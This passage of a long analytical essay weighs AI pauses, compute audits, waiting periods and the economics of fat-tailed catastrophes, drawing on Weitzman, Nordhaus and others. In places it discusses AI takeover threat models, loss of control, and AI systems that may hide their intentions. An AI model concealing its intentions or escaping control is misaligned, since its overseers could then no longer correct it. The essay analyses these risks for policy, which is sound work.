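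Auditing is a much less intrusive way to start. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how much compute they use for improving AI, for safety research and for serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. The auditors would need access to a few companies' records rather than everyone's computers.

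Lifland thinks nearly every proposal for slowing AI needs such audits, even those that don't restrict compute directly, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored machines. This is a strong argument for auditing, but it also explains why enforcement tends to grow, since any machine outside the system is a possible loophole. Auditors would also have to make difficult judgments. Gan notes that distinguishing safety research from capabilities work is harder than distinguishing training from serving customers.

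Tyranny is also a risk without a pause, because an unrestrained race could give enormous power to whichever company or government wins it. The critics themselves warned that a sudden jump in capability could leave immense power with one or a few AI systems. The fear of tyranny is therefore a weak objection to a few years of audits, but a serious one to a worldwide ban that lasts until ordinary computers can run dangerous AI.

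### A temporary pause that becomes permanent

Some moratoriums end quickly, while others lead to lasting restrictions. Biologists soon lifted their voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. But a 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground led to a 1963 treaty that is still in force, and in Germany, a planned three-month suspension of some nuclear power became part of the country's phase-out.

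An AI pause could last because nobody can meet the condition for lifting it. If developers have to prove that a system is safe, they must rule out that it is hiding its intentions, and nobody knows how to do that. The overhang also grows with each year of the pause, which makes restarting look more dangerous. People whose jobs the pause protects would also have a reason to defend it. In 2023, one critic estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date.

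Past moratoriums are weak evidence about whether an AI pause would backfire, partly because there are only a few. Countries also lost little money or military power by giving up human cloning, but they might lose a great deal of both by giving up advanced AI. Governments would therefore be under much more pressure to end an AI pause, perhaps before it had done any good.

How much risk of a permanent ban is acceptable depends on how much safer a pause would make AI. Suppose, for illustration, that launching AI now has a 90% chance of going well and that a pause would raise this to 95%. If a permanent ban would be as bad as a catastrophe, the pause is worthwhile only if it has less than about a 5% chance of becoming permanent. If life under a permanent ban would be half as good as life with safe AI, the limit rises to about 11%. If launching now were more dangerous, a pause would be worthwhile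 even with a higher chance of becoming permanent.

As a partial answer, Lifland would pause AI research first, in part to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The pause can therefore end if the negotiations fail. If they succeed, the slowdown lasts until people know with high confidence how to build very capable AI safely. Critics would say nobody may ever meet that standard. Lifland could reply that if nobody can meet it, the slowdown should continue, so the disagreement is again about how dangerous the AI would be.

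These four dangers partly exclude one another. A pause that is easy to evade pushes work elsewhere, but is unlikely to last for decades or give its enforcers much power. A strictly enforced worldwide pause prevents most of this displacement but makes the other three dangers worse. An analyst who counts all four in full against the same pause therefore overestimates the pause's risk.

### Whether limits on risk and delay are compatible

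A government might try to avoid these problems by promising to hold the monthly risk of catastrophe below a fixed limit and to end the delay before any rival could take the lead. Gan tests whether it could keep both promises, given that nobody knows how quickly safety research reduces danger.

Most of the inputs come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Lifland's proposals:

- **Speed and danger.** At full speed, development takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of control.
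- **Delay.** A rival would need about 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. No stage of development may therefore arrive more than 12 months late, and the whole process may take up to 30 months.
- **Risk limit.** The hazard rate may not exceed 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% a month for each.
- **Safety research.** When a company spends 5% of its compute on safety research, each month of work removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan chose this figure to match the group's judgment that strict regulation could cut the 75% to about 40%.

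Without any safety research, the final system would have a hazard rate of 2.82 a month just from operating. That is about 57 times the limit, so researchers have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to meet it.

At the usual 5% of compute, one halving takes about eight months. If the company puts all its compute into safety, it uses 20 times as much, but Gan assumes diminishing returns, so the research goes only 2.7 times as fast. One halving then takes 2.9 months, and the total time needed is

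5.8 × 2.9 ≈ 17 months

The unrounded figures give 17.2 months, well under the 30 available. If safety research were only 57% as productive, that figure would rise to 30. At any lower productivity, no policy can keep both promises.

The 17 months is a minimum, because a company that puts all its compute into safety can't develop anything. Gan therefore works out a feasible plan, in which the company does only safety research for the first 12 months. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it can develop AI at the original speed with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety. The company can keep both promises under this plan if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. The chance of catastrophe is 8% at that threshold and 2% at the full assumed productivity, compared with 75% at full speed.

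Customers would get nothing for 30 months and would lose 13% of the service's value over five years. It is hard to imagine any company accepting such a long stop. If regulators could be sure that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, the company could stop for only 7.5 months and then serve customers with about 39% of its compute. Customers would lose 4.1% of the service's value over five years, and the chance of catastrophe would be 8%.

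Gan says these inputs are judgments, not estimates. The 75% full-speed risk is much higher than the medians of 5% to 10% in the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites. If that risk were 25%, and the limit and the productivity of safety research stayed the same, the final system would need only about 3.6 halvings, which would take about ten and a half months. The more important unknown is that productivity, which nobody has measured in this way. The plan also relies on early safety research still applying to much more capable systems. If half of that knowledge became useless along the way, even the full assumed productivity would not be enough.

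The model doesn't include the rival, only a fixed 12-month allowance for delay. If the allowance were six months, safety research would have to be at least 72% as productive as assumed, rather than 57%, for any policy to work. The 8% also excludes any catastrophe that the rival's AI causes. The model therefore addresses whether a pause could make one country's AI safe in time, but not whether displacement would cancel the benefit.

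The model can be used to estimate how lasting a pause would be. If a regulator slows development as much as necessary to stay within the risk limit, the delay is 12 months at the assumed productivity of safety research, 25 months at half that productivity, and 52 months at a quarter. A pause that depends on safety therefore becomes long when safety research goes badly. A fixed end date would make the length of the delay predictable but leave the risk uncertain.

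Gan's results also bear on an early argument that a pause would come too soon to be useful, because researchers would have only weak systems to study. In the basic version of the model, pausing at the start is best, and a 12-month pause with extra safety research then cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If stronger systems made safety research up to three times as productive, and half of the earlier knowledge was lost, the best time to pause would be in the tenth month, but waiting until then instead of pausing immediately would lower the risk only from 30% to 27%. In the basic version, the same pause does more harm than good if it begins after about month 17, so starting somewhat too early is a much smaller mistake than starting too late.

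A monthly limit also gives less protection than it seems to. A company that stayed exactly at Gan's limit for all 30 months would have a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The plan is much safer than that only because its hazard stays far below the limit most of the time.

### Measures in late 2026

Companies have so far adopted much milder measures than the pauses in these models. In November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic was delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted better security and alignment first, and he said no incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks very substantial in such a close race.

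Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay shifts the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Most progress continues during the delay because the company keeps doing its other research.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving capabilities. Amodei wants a law that would make all frontier companies wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would go further and let companies use at most 15% of their compute to improve capabilities. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence.

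| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in training one model | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before each new model does capability research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; 37 days for superintelligence | Lifland; Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months for full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months for automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
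| 15% cap on compute for capabilities, from January 2027 | About a year for an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves itself | Larsen and Dean |

The waiting periods have modest effects because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The estimates of these effects assume that companies wait with every new model throughout this period of rapid progress. All the figures come from the AI Futures Project or from people using its model, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

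Anthropic's training delay is unlikely to backfire. It creates almost no overhang, needs no new enforcement powers and has an expected end date. A rival could gain a few weeks on one model, but Lifland estimates that Anthropic loses only a few days of progress. Because the effect on progress is so small, the delay itself also does little good. At the rate Gan assumes, three extra days of ordinary safety research would remove less than 1% of later hazard. Any real benefit must come from how the company uses the time. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could easily matter more than the delay.

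A compulsory waiting period raises more of the concerns. Companies could evade it with unmonitored compute, so it would need audits. It also wouldn't bind foreign rivals, and it could increase risk if safety research achieved nothing, because companies would spend longer with dangerous systems. Gan tests an extreme version, in which companies do their research with models from 21 months earlier. If safety research is useless, this raises the chance of catastrophe by 17 percentage points. Under ten assumptions about how safety research works, the effect ranges from a 12-point increase to a 36-point reduction. A 60-day wait would have much smaller effects in either direction.

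Many people who fear losing control of AI think these measures do far too little. In an earlier essay, Amodei hoped that slowing down would gain a year or two, while Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) can hardly believe how small the 14-day commitment is, and wants development to stop. Larsen and Dean think even the year their own proposal would provide would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to set up a more lasting international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks a takeover could come within six to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If he is right about the timing, most of these measures are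 too weak to matter, and there is little time to negotiate with China first.

Governments could also reduce the risk without delaying AI. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a rule that shifts compute from customers to safety research and leaves capabilities work unchanged. The rule cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. Because AI arrives on the same date, there is no overhang and no rival catches up. But a 51% chance of catastrophe is far worse than the 8% that Gan's year-long stop might achieve, so anyone who believes the higher figures has a strong reason to accept some of the dangers of a pause.

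## Ranking two options that both have fat tails

The models of geoengineering and AI pauses give definite answers partly because they limit how bad an outcome can be. Productivity losses in Hartzmark and Shue's model can't exceed 100%, for example, and Gan's counts only one kind of catastrophe. Without such a limit, the expected loss from each option may be infinite, in which case comparing expected losses can't rank them. Weitzman's dismal theorem shows how this can happen even when no single outcome is infinitely bad.

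### The dismal theorem

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) starts with a bell curve for how much people's consumption will grow or shrink over about two centuries, after subtracting climate damage. If analysts knew the curve's spread, extreme losses would be too improbable to add much to the expected loss. But they have to estimate the spread from limited evidence, so they must average over all the values it might have.

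This averaging fattens the tail. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 with 90% probability and 3 with 10% probability. The chance of a result more than 6 below the average is then 0.23%, almost all from the case where the standard deviation is 3. If the standard deviation were known to be 1, the chance would be one in a billion. Weitzman allows the standard deviation to be any size, and the probability of larger values falls only as a power of their size, so the averaged curve has a fat tail. More evidence makes this tail thinner, but it stays fat after any finite number of observations.

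The other half of the theorem concerns how much people mind losses. Weitzman uses a standard utility function, in which an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are. If their *relative risk aversion* is 2, halving their consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable. If consumption falls in steps that each divide it by about 2.7, each step multiplies the value of an extra dollar by about 7.4.

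Suppose the probability falls as the 30th power of the number of steps. Between 10 and 11 steps, it falls by a factor of about 17, which is more than the 7.4-fold rise in value. Between 20 and 21 steps, it falls by a factor of only 4.3, so probability times value grows, and it keeps growing with every further step. The total is therefore infinite, which implies that people today should be willing to give up any amount for one guaranteed extra unit of future consumption.

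In this example, the growth begins only after 15 steps, when people consume less than a three-millionth of what they do today. Nobody could live on that, so Weitzman adds a floor below which society dies. The floor depends on how much people would pay to avoid death. If a life is worth 100 times a person's yearly consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption. If the survival of civilization is worth 1,000 times yearly consumption for each person, the floor is about 0.1%.

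A floor on how bad the outcome can be makes the expected loss finite, but the answer then depends on where the floor is set. Under Weitzman's formula, people would give up 83% of their consumption to eliminate a 0.5% chance of the end of civilization if they valued its survival at 1,000 times yearly consumption. If they valued it at 100 times, they would give up 33%.

Weitzman calls the theorem a "generalized precautionary principle" and thinks it supports more caution about greenhouse gases. That is reasonable if emitting has a fat tail and cutting emissions doesn't. But if both options have infinite expected losses, the difference between those losses is undefined. Even making one catastrophe a thousand times less likely leaves its expected loss infinite. Weitzman admits he doesn't fully know how to compare the tail of climate change with the tails of remedies such as nuclear power and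 geoengineering, though he wants much more research on geoengineering.

### Nordhaus's limits on the theorem

*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) argues that the dismal theorem requires very strong assumptions. Nordhaus imagines officials deciding how far from an earthquake fault people may build. They plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000 years, then in 10,000. If the safe distance levels off, rare earthquakes matter but there is still a best policy. If the distance keeps growing, there is no best policy. The dismal theorem describes only this second, much more extreme situation.

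A fat tail alone isn't enough for the theorem to apply, because the harm must also grow faster than the probability falls. Nordhaus studied the economic history of 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Among ten-year periods in which output per person fell by at least 15%, the chance of a larger fall was roughly inversely proportional to its size raised to the power 4.2. Using a cautious exponent of 3, he calculates that the theorem would apply only if relative risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally find.

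The evidence is less reassuring than that. Nordhaus's fitted exponent describes the chance of exceeding a given loss, so a risk aversion of 3 would be enough. For falls of more than 70%, he estimates the exponent at only 2.4, give or take 0.75, which is not clearly above the risk aversion of 2 that Weitzman uses. The most extreme observations all come from Liberia. The philosopher Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, also objects that Nordhaus assumes future climate catastrophes will resemble past disasters that happened without extreme warming. Countries that collapsed in the past could also get help from countries that hadn't.

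Nordhaus also criticises Weitzman for combining the 22 published distributions of climate sensitivity by averaging their 5% values. If the studies use partly independent evidence, combining them should leave less uncertainty than a typical study has alone. This criticism weakens the modest evidence for a fat tail that Weitzman drew from the studies.

Nordhaus's most important point for choosing between options is that the theorem leaves out policy. If nobody can prevent the worst asteroid impacts, they are equally likely under every option, so they don't affect the choice, however terrible they are. The utility function also has absurd implications, since a society that followed it would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how unlikely the asteroid was to hit.

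### Which criticisms succeed

Millner (2013) reviews the main criticisms in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* and finds that several hold against Weitzman's original theorem but not against a modified version.

Some economists object that society wouldn't give up everything even if it placed an infinite value on the first guaranteed unit of future consumption. Once future people are guaranteed a little, another unit is worth a finite amount to them, so society would save only part of its income. Millner accepts this reasoning but doubts that anyone can guarantee future consumption, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long. In his version of the problem, cutting emissions makes extreme warming less likely but doesn't rule it out.

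Suppose the chance of warming by more than *T* degrees falls in proportion to 1/*T*ᵃ, and the harm from *T* degrees of warming rises in proportion to *T*ᵇ. The expected loss is finite only if *a* is greater than *b*. If strong enough emissions cuts can raise *a* above *b*, society should cut at least that much. If no cut can, the expected loss is infinite under every policy. In one simple climate model, *a* is 1, while a common assumption about damages and a risk aversion of 2 make *b* equal to 2. Millner therefore thinks nobody can rule out that every policy has an infinite expected loss.

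Other critics point out that temperatures can't rise without limit. Nordhaus uses 400,000 years of Antarctic ice data to argue that doubling carbon dioxide can't cause more than about 12°C of warming. Millner adds that if climate sensitivity is very high, the full warming takes so long to arrive that only a limited amount can occur by any given date. But the loss can be unlimited even if warming isn't. Standard economic models assume that people would still consume something at temperatures high enough to boil their blood. If consumption falls to zero at some attainable temperature, even a tiny chance of reaching that temperature makes the expected loss infinite, provided relative risk aversion is at least 1.

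Millner thinks the criticism of the utility function succeeds. Economists use this function largely because it is convenient, and they don't have to treat zero consumption as infinitely bad. If the function levels off as consumption approaches zero, the expected loss is finite however fat the tail is. But someone still has to decide how bad the worst outcome is, and that decision can change which option looks better.

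### A ranking that depends on the rarest losses

A simple example shows how this happens. Suppose that, for any *x* above 1, the chance that an option causes a loss greater than *x* is

*k* × *x*^(−*a*)

Here *k* is the chance of a loss greater than 1, and *a* determines how quickly larger losses become rarer. The harm, or *disutility*, of a loss of size *x* is *x*³, so a loss twice as large is eight times as bad. For simplicity, we ignore losses below 1. Expected disutility is infinite whenever *a* is 3 or less, as it is for every option here.

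If two options both have *a* = 2, but one has *k* = 0.02 and the other has *k* = 0.01, both have infinite expected disutility. But if an analyst counts losses only up to some cap, the option with *k* = 0.02 is exactly twice as bad, whatever the cap. The option with *k* = 0.01 is clearly better, even though comparing the two infinities can't show this.

Now compare option A, which has *a* = 2 and *k* = 0.01, with option B, which has *a* = 1.5 and *k* = 0.002. Option A is five times as likely to cause a loss greater than 1. But its tail thins faster, so option B is more likely to cause any loss greater than 25. If the analyst counts losses up to a cap *M* and ignores larger ones, the expected disutilities are

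Option A: 0.02 × (*M* − 1)

Option B: 0.002 × (*M*^1.5 − 1)

These are equal when the cap *M* is about 98. Option A is worse below that value, and option B is worse above it.

A computer simulation that never samples losses above the cap ignores them. This is wrong for a real limit such as extinction, because a disaster more than large enough to kill everyone still kills everyone. If losses above the cap are counted as equal to the cap, the ranking changes at about 55.

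| Cap on losses | A, ignoring larger losses | B, ignoring larger losses | A, counting larger losses at the cap | B, counting larger losses at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 1.48 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2.98 | 4.00 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 63 | 30 | 126 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2,000 | 300 | 4,000 |

*Expected disutility of options A and B.*

The chance of a loss greater than 25 is one in 62,500 under either option, so the ranking depends on events so rare that nobody is likely to have any record of them. The ranking is also very sensitive to the exponent. If option B had an exponent of 1.7 instead of 1.5, and losses above the cap were counted at the cap, the ranking would change at a cap of about 510 instead of 55. The uncertainty in Nordhaus's estimate of the exponent for the largest economic collapses is nearly four times that 0.2 difference.

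Climate researchers know little about the tails. In *Understanding the Improbable*, a survey of fat tails in environmental economics, Conte and Kelly (2021) wrote that they knew of no study that had tested whether the tails of published climate sensitivity distributions decline exponentially or as a power law. They also found that researchers poorly understood how geoengineering would change the tail of the distribution of future consumption.

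### Possible ways out

Extinction limits the number of deaths, but the ranking still depends on the scale of the other losses. Suppose a loss of 1 means 10 million deaths, so killing the roughly 8 billion people alive today is a loss of 800. Option B is then nearly four times as bad as option A. If a loss of 1 instead means a billion deaths, extinction is a loss of 8, and option A is more than twice as bad as option B. Counting future generations raises the limit and makes option B look worse.

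Caps matter less when the assumed damage is mild. Conte and Kelly describe a study in which people would pay 3% to 5% of consumption to eliminate all climate damage, whether the limit on warming was 20°C or 50°C. That study assumed that 11°C of warming would cost only 20% of output. In another study, the best amount to pay rose from 10% of consumption to 99% when the researchers lowered the floor on consumption from 0.5% to 0.00001% of today's level.

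Another approach is to compare the options in each possible situation and add up only the differences. Risks that both options share then cancel, such as an asteroid strike that neither could cause or prevent. This is very useful when the fat tail comes from a shared risk, but it fails when each option has a fat tail of its own. Geoengineering, for example, could prevent enormous losses if climate sensitivity is very high, but could cause them if a war ended the programme. If both kinds of loss have infinite expected value, the sum contains an infinite gain and an infinite loss, and the total depends on the order in which the analyst adds the differences.

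The analyst could instead keep raising the cap and choose the option that eventually stays ahead. This rule favors option A, which is better at every cap above 55. But the result depends entirely on the exponents, and the rule can lead to extreme policies. Millner finds that when every climate policy has an infinite expected loss, the rule either selects no policy or selects spending all present consumption on cutting emissions.

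*Stochastic dominance* compares options without assuming how bad each loss is. One option dominates another if it is no more likely to cause a loss above any given size, and less likely for at least one size. Anyone who prefers smaller losses should choose the dominant option. In the earlier pair, the option with *k* = 0.01 dominates the one with *k* = 0.02. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is more likely than B to exceed any threshold below 25 but less likely to exceed any threshold above it. A weaker test, for people who think each extra unit of loss is worse than the one before, can't rank them either. The average loss is 0.02 under A and 0.006 under B, so people who mind every unit of loss equally will choose B, while people who are much more worried about extreme losses may choose A.

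Dominance is mainly useful for choosing between versions of the same measure. An AI pause with better pandemic defences probably dominates the same pause without them, unless the defences create new dangers. Dominance is unlikely to settle whether to pause at all, because pausing and not pausing each make some disasters more likely and others less likely.

A bounded utility function limits how much a loss can matter instead of limiting its size. In the example, a cap of 55 means no disaster can be more than about 166,000 times as bad as a loss of 1. People who think the worst possible disaster is 10,000 times as bad as that loss should choose option B, and people who think it is a million times as bad should choose option A. Their disagreement is about values, so better forecasts wouldn't resolve it.

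Millner cites a theorem by the economist Graciela Chichilnisky that if utility is bounded, sufficiently improbable events can't reverse a preference. He concludes that with any bound, however large, the dismal theorem is no longer a problem for choosing policies. That is too optimistic in practice, because how improbable an event must be depends on the bound and the options. An analyst can't use the theorem to decide whether one in 100,000 is small enough to ignore. Millner also shows that adding up people's utilities can produce an infinite loss even if each person's utility is bounded, because a tiny minority of extremely cautious people can dominate the total.

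Some analysts ignore very small probabilities. If they leave out each option's worst outcomes, up to a combined probability of one in 100,000, option A is worse, with an expected disutility of 0.61 compared with 0.40 for option B. If they leave out only one in a million, option B is worse, at 4.0 compared with 2.0 for option A. The ranking therefore depends on the threshold. It also depends on the period considered, since a risk of one in a million each year is about one in 10,000 over a century. Weitzman objects that a probability should not be set to zero just because it is small and imprecise. Estimates of the risks from AI and geoengineering are usually far too large to be ignored under such a threshold.

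### Why catastrophes can't be assessed one at a time

Every approach so far treats the two options as if nothing else could go wrong. In *Averting Catastrophes*, the economists Martin and Pindyck (2015) show that other catastrophes can change whether preventing a particular one is worthwhile. They imagine two catastrophes, each of which will halve consumption at a future date unless averted. Relative risk aversion is 2, and people pay for prevention by giving up part of their consumption both now and at that date.

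If only one catastrophe were possible, people would give up as much as 33% of consumption to avert it. If the other were still coming, they would give up 40%, because they would be poorer in the future and would place more value on what they had left. They would give up 60% to avert both, which is less than twice the 40% they would give up to avert one.

Suppose averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each one looks worth averting on its own, since averting it is worth 40%. But after people have averted one, averting the other is worth only 33% of what remains, which is less than it costs, so the best plan is to avert exactly one. Averting both is still better than averting neither, so an analyst who compared only those two plans would miss the best one.

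Dealing with the most serious catastrophe first can also be a mistake. In an example with three catastrophes, Martin and Pindyck find that if only one can be averted, it should be the one with by far the largest benefit, but the best plan overall is to avert only the other two. According to Conte and Kelly, a simple application of the model to seven real dangers recommends averting five. Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* points out that the choice of which to avert depends on people's risk aversion and patience.

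Martin and Pindyck focus on precautions that compete for money, but a precaution can also make catastrophes more likely to occur together, as when a war ends a geoengineering programme. With the same utility function, the disutility at the future date is 1 if nothing happens, 2 after one catastrophe and 4 after both. If each catastrophe has a 50% chance, the expected disutility is 2 when exactly one of them always happens, 2.25 when they are independent, and 2.5 when either both happen or neither does. An analyst who assesses each catastrophe separately sees the same two 50% risks in all three cases.

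### Unknown tails are not equal tails

If a precaution and its alternative both have fat tails, it doesn't follow that the tails are equal, or that nobody knows which is worse. People confuse these three claims when they argue that the terrible worst cases cancel out, so ordinary costs and benefits should decide.

One option can be more dangerous than another even when both have fat tails. This is true of the options with *k* = 0.02 and *k* = 0.01, one of which is clearly worse. Sometimes only one option could plausibly lead to a catastrophe. Frank considers whether aggressive emissions cuts could cause a "mitigation catastrophe" comparable to the climate one. Like Steel, he finds no scientifically plausible way for this to happen, and he thinks the consequences of too much pessimism about the climate are better known and easier to manage. That is a good argument for cutting emissions, but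 it doesn't apply to geoengineering or an AI pause, because both could plausibly contribute to a catastrophe.

The extremes cancel only if both options are equally likely to cause a loss above any given extreme size. That strong claim needs evidence, and Weitzman rejects it for climate change. He lists other possible catastrophes, including pandemics, asteroids, biotechnology and "runaway computer systems", but argues that researchers know more about some of them. Astronomers have data on asteroid orbits and past impacts. Countless mutations have already undergone natural selection, which makes it less likely that genetically modified crops would overrun wild species. Weitzman admits that his ranking may be little more than intuition, and he made it in 2009, when AI was far less capable. But he is right to look for evidence about each tail instead of assuming they match.

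Not knowing which tail is worse is no reason to treat the two as equal. One way to tell the difference is to imagine making one option slightly safer. If the options were exactly equal, this would make it the better choice, but if nobody could compare them before, a small improvement will usually leave people just as unsure.

In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes simple from complex cluelessness. A driver who stops for a pedestrian slightly changes who meets whom, and may therefore change who is born. One of those people could become a tyrant, but this is just as likely if the driver doesn't stop. In such simple cases, it is reasonable to treat the unknown effects as equal. In complex cases, people have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions but don't know how to weigh them. Geoengineering and AI pauses are complex cases, because the dangers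 on each side have different causes and evidence.

### Ranges of probabilities

Greaves explores the idea that in complex cases people should use *imprecise probabilities*, a set of probability estimates instead of a single one. Suppose measure X has a 1% to 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and measure Y has a 3% to 4% chance. Nobody can narrow the ranges, and the two chances can vary independently.

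A strict rule prefers one measure only if it is better on every estimate in the set. If estimates of X's chance of causing a catastrophe range from 1% to 5%, and X is better than Y at 1% but worse at 5%, the rule prefers neither. The two measures aren't tied, because any small improvement to X would break a tie. Here, lowering X's range by half a percentage point still wouldn't make the rule prefer X.

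Other rules do favor one option, such as the cautious rule of comparing the highest chance in each range, which favors Y because 4% is lower than 5%. This resembles maximin, but it uses the worst probability instead of the worst outcome. Comparing the midpoints favors X, at 3% against 3.5%. More evidence about the catastrophe might narrow the ranges, but people can't use it to decide which rule to follow while the ranges are still wide.

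In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Lewis (2023) objects that imprecise probabilities tend to make people too sceptical. If the ranges are wide enough, the strict rule can't recommend any major policy over another. Lewis would keep a single best estimate but treat it as fragile, meaning that further evidence or thought could easily change it. This approach is more useful to a government, which has to choose, and it also shows where more research could change the decision.

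But a single estimate doesn't remove the problem with fat tails, because even a small chance of a very fat tail can account for most of the expected disutility. Suppose an analyst is 99% sure that an option's exponent is 2.5 but gives a 1% chance to 1.5, with the same *k* in both cases. With a cap of 10,000, that 1% chance accounts for about 97% of the expected disutility. If the analyst gives both options a small chance of an exponent of 1.5, and the caps are high, the ranking depends mostly on a guess about which chance is larger. Reporting only the best estimate would hide this dependence.

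Two options can sometimes be ranked even when their ranges of estimated risk overlap. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is between 1% and 5% with one measure and between 2% and 6% with another, but the first is always one percentage point lower because both depend on the same unknown. The first measure is then safer on every estimate. The same could be true of two versions of an AI pause. Nobody knows how dangerous advanced AI is, but a version that produces more safety research in the same time, with no additional side effects, is safer however great the danger is. People can therefore sometimes agree on how to improve a precaution even when they can't determine whether to take it.

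## Designing precautions that can be stopped or reversed

People who can't tell which of two options is safer may still be able to make one of them easier to abandon. This helps only if they will learn something useful while there is still time to change course. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the French economist Claude Henry, in separate work that year, showed how to value the chance to learn and change course.

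### The value of keeping a choice open

The basic case is a piece of wild land that its owner could develop now or later, but that can't become wild again once developed. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, treats this as a decision over two periods. In an example with invented figures, development earns 3 in the first period and 10 in the second, while land that is still wild in the second period will be worth either 20 or 2, with equal chances.

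If the owner will learn nothing in the meantime, developing at once is worth 13 and preserving the land throughout is worth 11 on average, so the owner should develop. If the owner will instead find out before the second period what the wild land is worth, the owner can keep it if it is worth 20, or develop it and earn 10 if it is worth only 2. Preserving the land at first is now worth 15 on average, so the owner should wait.

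The prospect of learning has raised the value of preserving from 11 to 15. Economists call this increase of 4 the *quasi-option value*. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes this value of learning to somebody who preserves from the net value of preserving, which here is 15 − 13 = 2. Waiting is therefore better by 2, not 4. The 15 already includes the benefit of learning, so an analyst who added the 4 to it would count that benefit twice.

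According to the OECD, the argument requires uncertainty, an irreversible step and an opportunity to learn more. People tend to take the last for granted. A moratorium without any research has little or no quasi-option value, however uncertain and irreversible the danger is.

Under Sunstein's Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, a government should be willing to pay extra to keep its options open when a harm can't be undone and better information is likely to arrive. The principle supports leaving the stratosphere alone and keeping advanced AI switched off only if people can undo that restraint.

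### Irreversibility on both sides

Kolstad (1996) points out in *Uncertainty, Learning, Stock Externalities and Capital Irreversibilities* that climate policy involves two kinds of irreversibility. One reason to cut emissions early is that carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. But nobody can recover the money spent on replacing a power plant if warming turns out to be mild, which is a reason to wait.

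Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, works out which of the two outweighs the other in a simple case. A policy costs $2 billion and ends emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton does $20 of harm for every year it stays in the environment. The benefits are worth $2.5 billion, so an ordinary cost-benefit comparison favours acting now. But in ten years people will learn whether the yearly harm per ton from then on will be $10 or $30, which are equally likely, and at $10 the policy isn't worth its cost.

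| Possible harm per ton each year | Share of the pollutant that decays each year | Better choice | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 or $30 | 2% | Wait ten years | $87 million |
| $10 or $30 | 1% | Act now | $162 million |
| $0 or $40 | 2% | Wait ten years | $506 million |
| $0 or $40 | 1% | Wait ten years | $341 million |

The second row is unsurprising, since a longer-lasting pollutant is a stronger reason to act. The third is odd because the argument for waiting has become stronger even though the worst case has become worse. Pindyck explains that if the harm proves to be high, people who waited will adopt the policy anyway, so the value of waiting comes from the money they save if the harm proves to be low.

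This depends on the average harm staying at $20. If the high figure rose to $40 while the low one stayed at $10, acting now would be slightly better than waiting. The model also assumes that nothing disastrous happens during the ten years of waiting, so it doesn't justify waiting if a catastrophe could happen before the information arrives.

Pindyck also considers a policy that people can cancel to recover part of its cost. On the figures in the first row, acting now is better if cancelling after ten years would recover more than about three-quarters of the $2 billion. Being able to reverse a precaution can therefore be a reason to adopt it sooner. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* similarly finds that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it leaves people more flexible.

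Most real decisions can be reversed only partly or at a cost. Mäler finds that if restoring developed land costs a fixed amount per unit, the prospect of learning more can favour either more or less development at first, depending on how much the owner would have developed anyway. He suggests this may be why serious scholars disagree about whether uncertainty is a reason to cut greenhouse gases faster.

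A large geoengineering programme is hard to stop safely. But a country that forgoes the technology can't suddenly produce tested aircraft and particles in an emergency, or bring back species that the heat has driven extinct. Launching a superintelligent AI may be irreversible, but so are the deaths during a pause, and the pause itself may become permanent. Keeping options open is good advice in both cases, but deciding which side it favours requires comparing what each choice rules out.

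### A trial that people can stop

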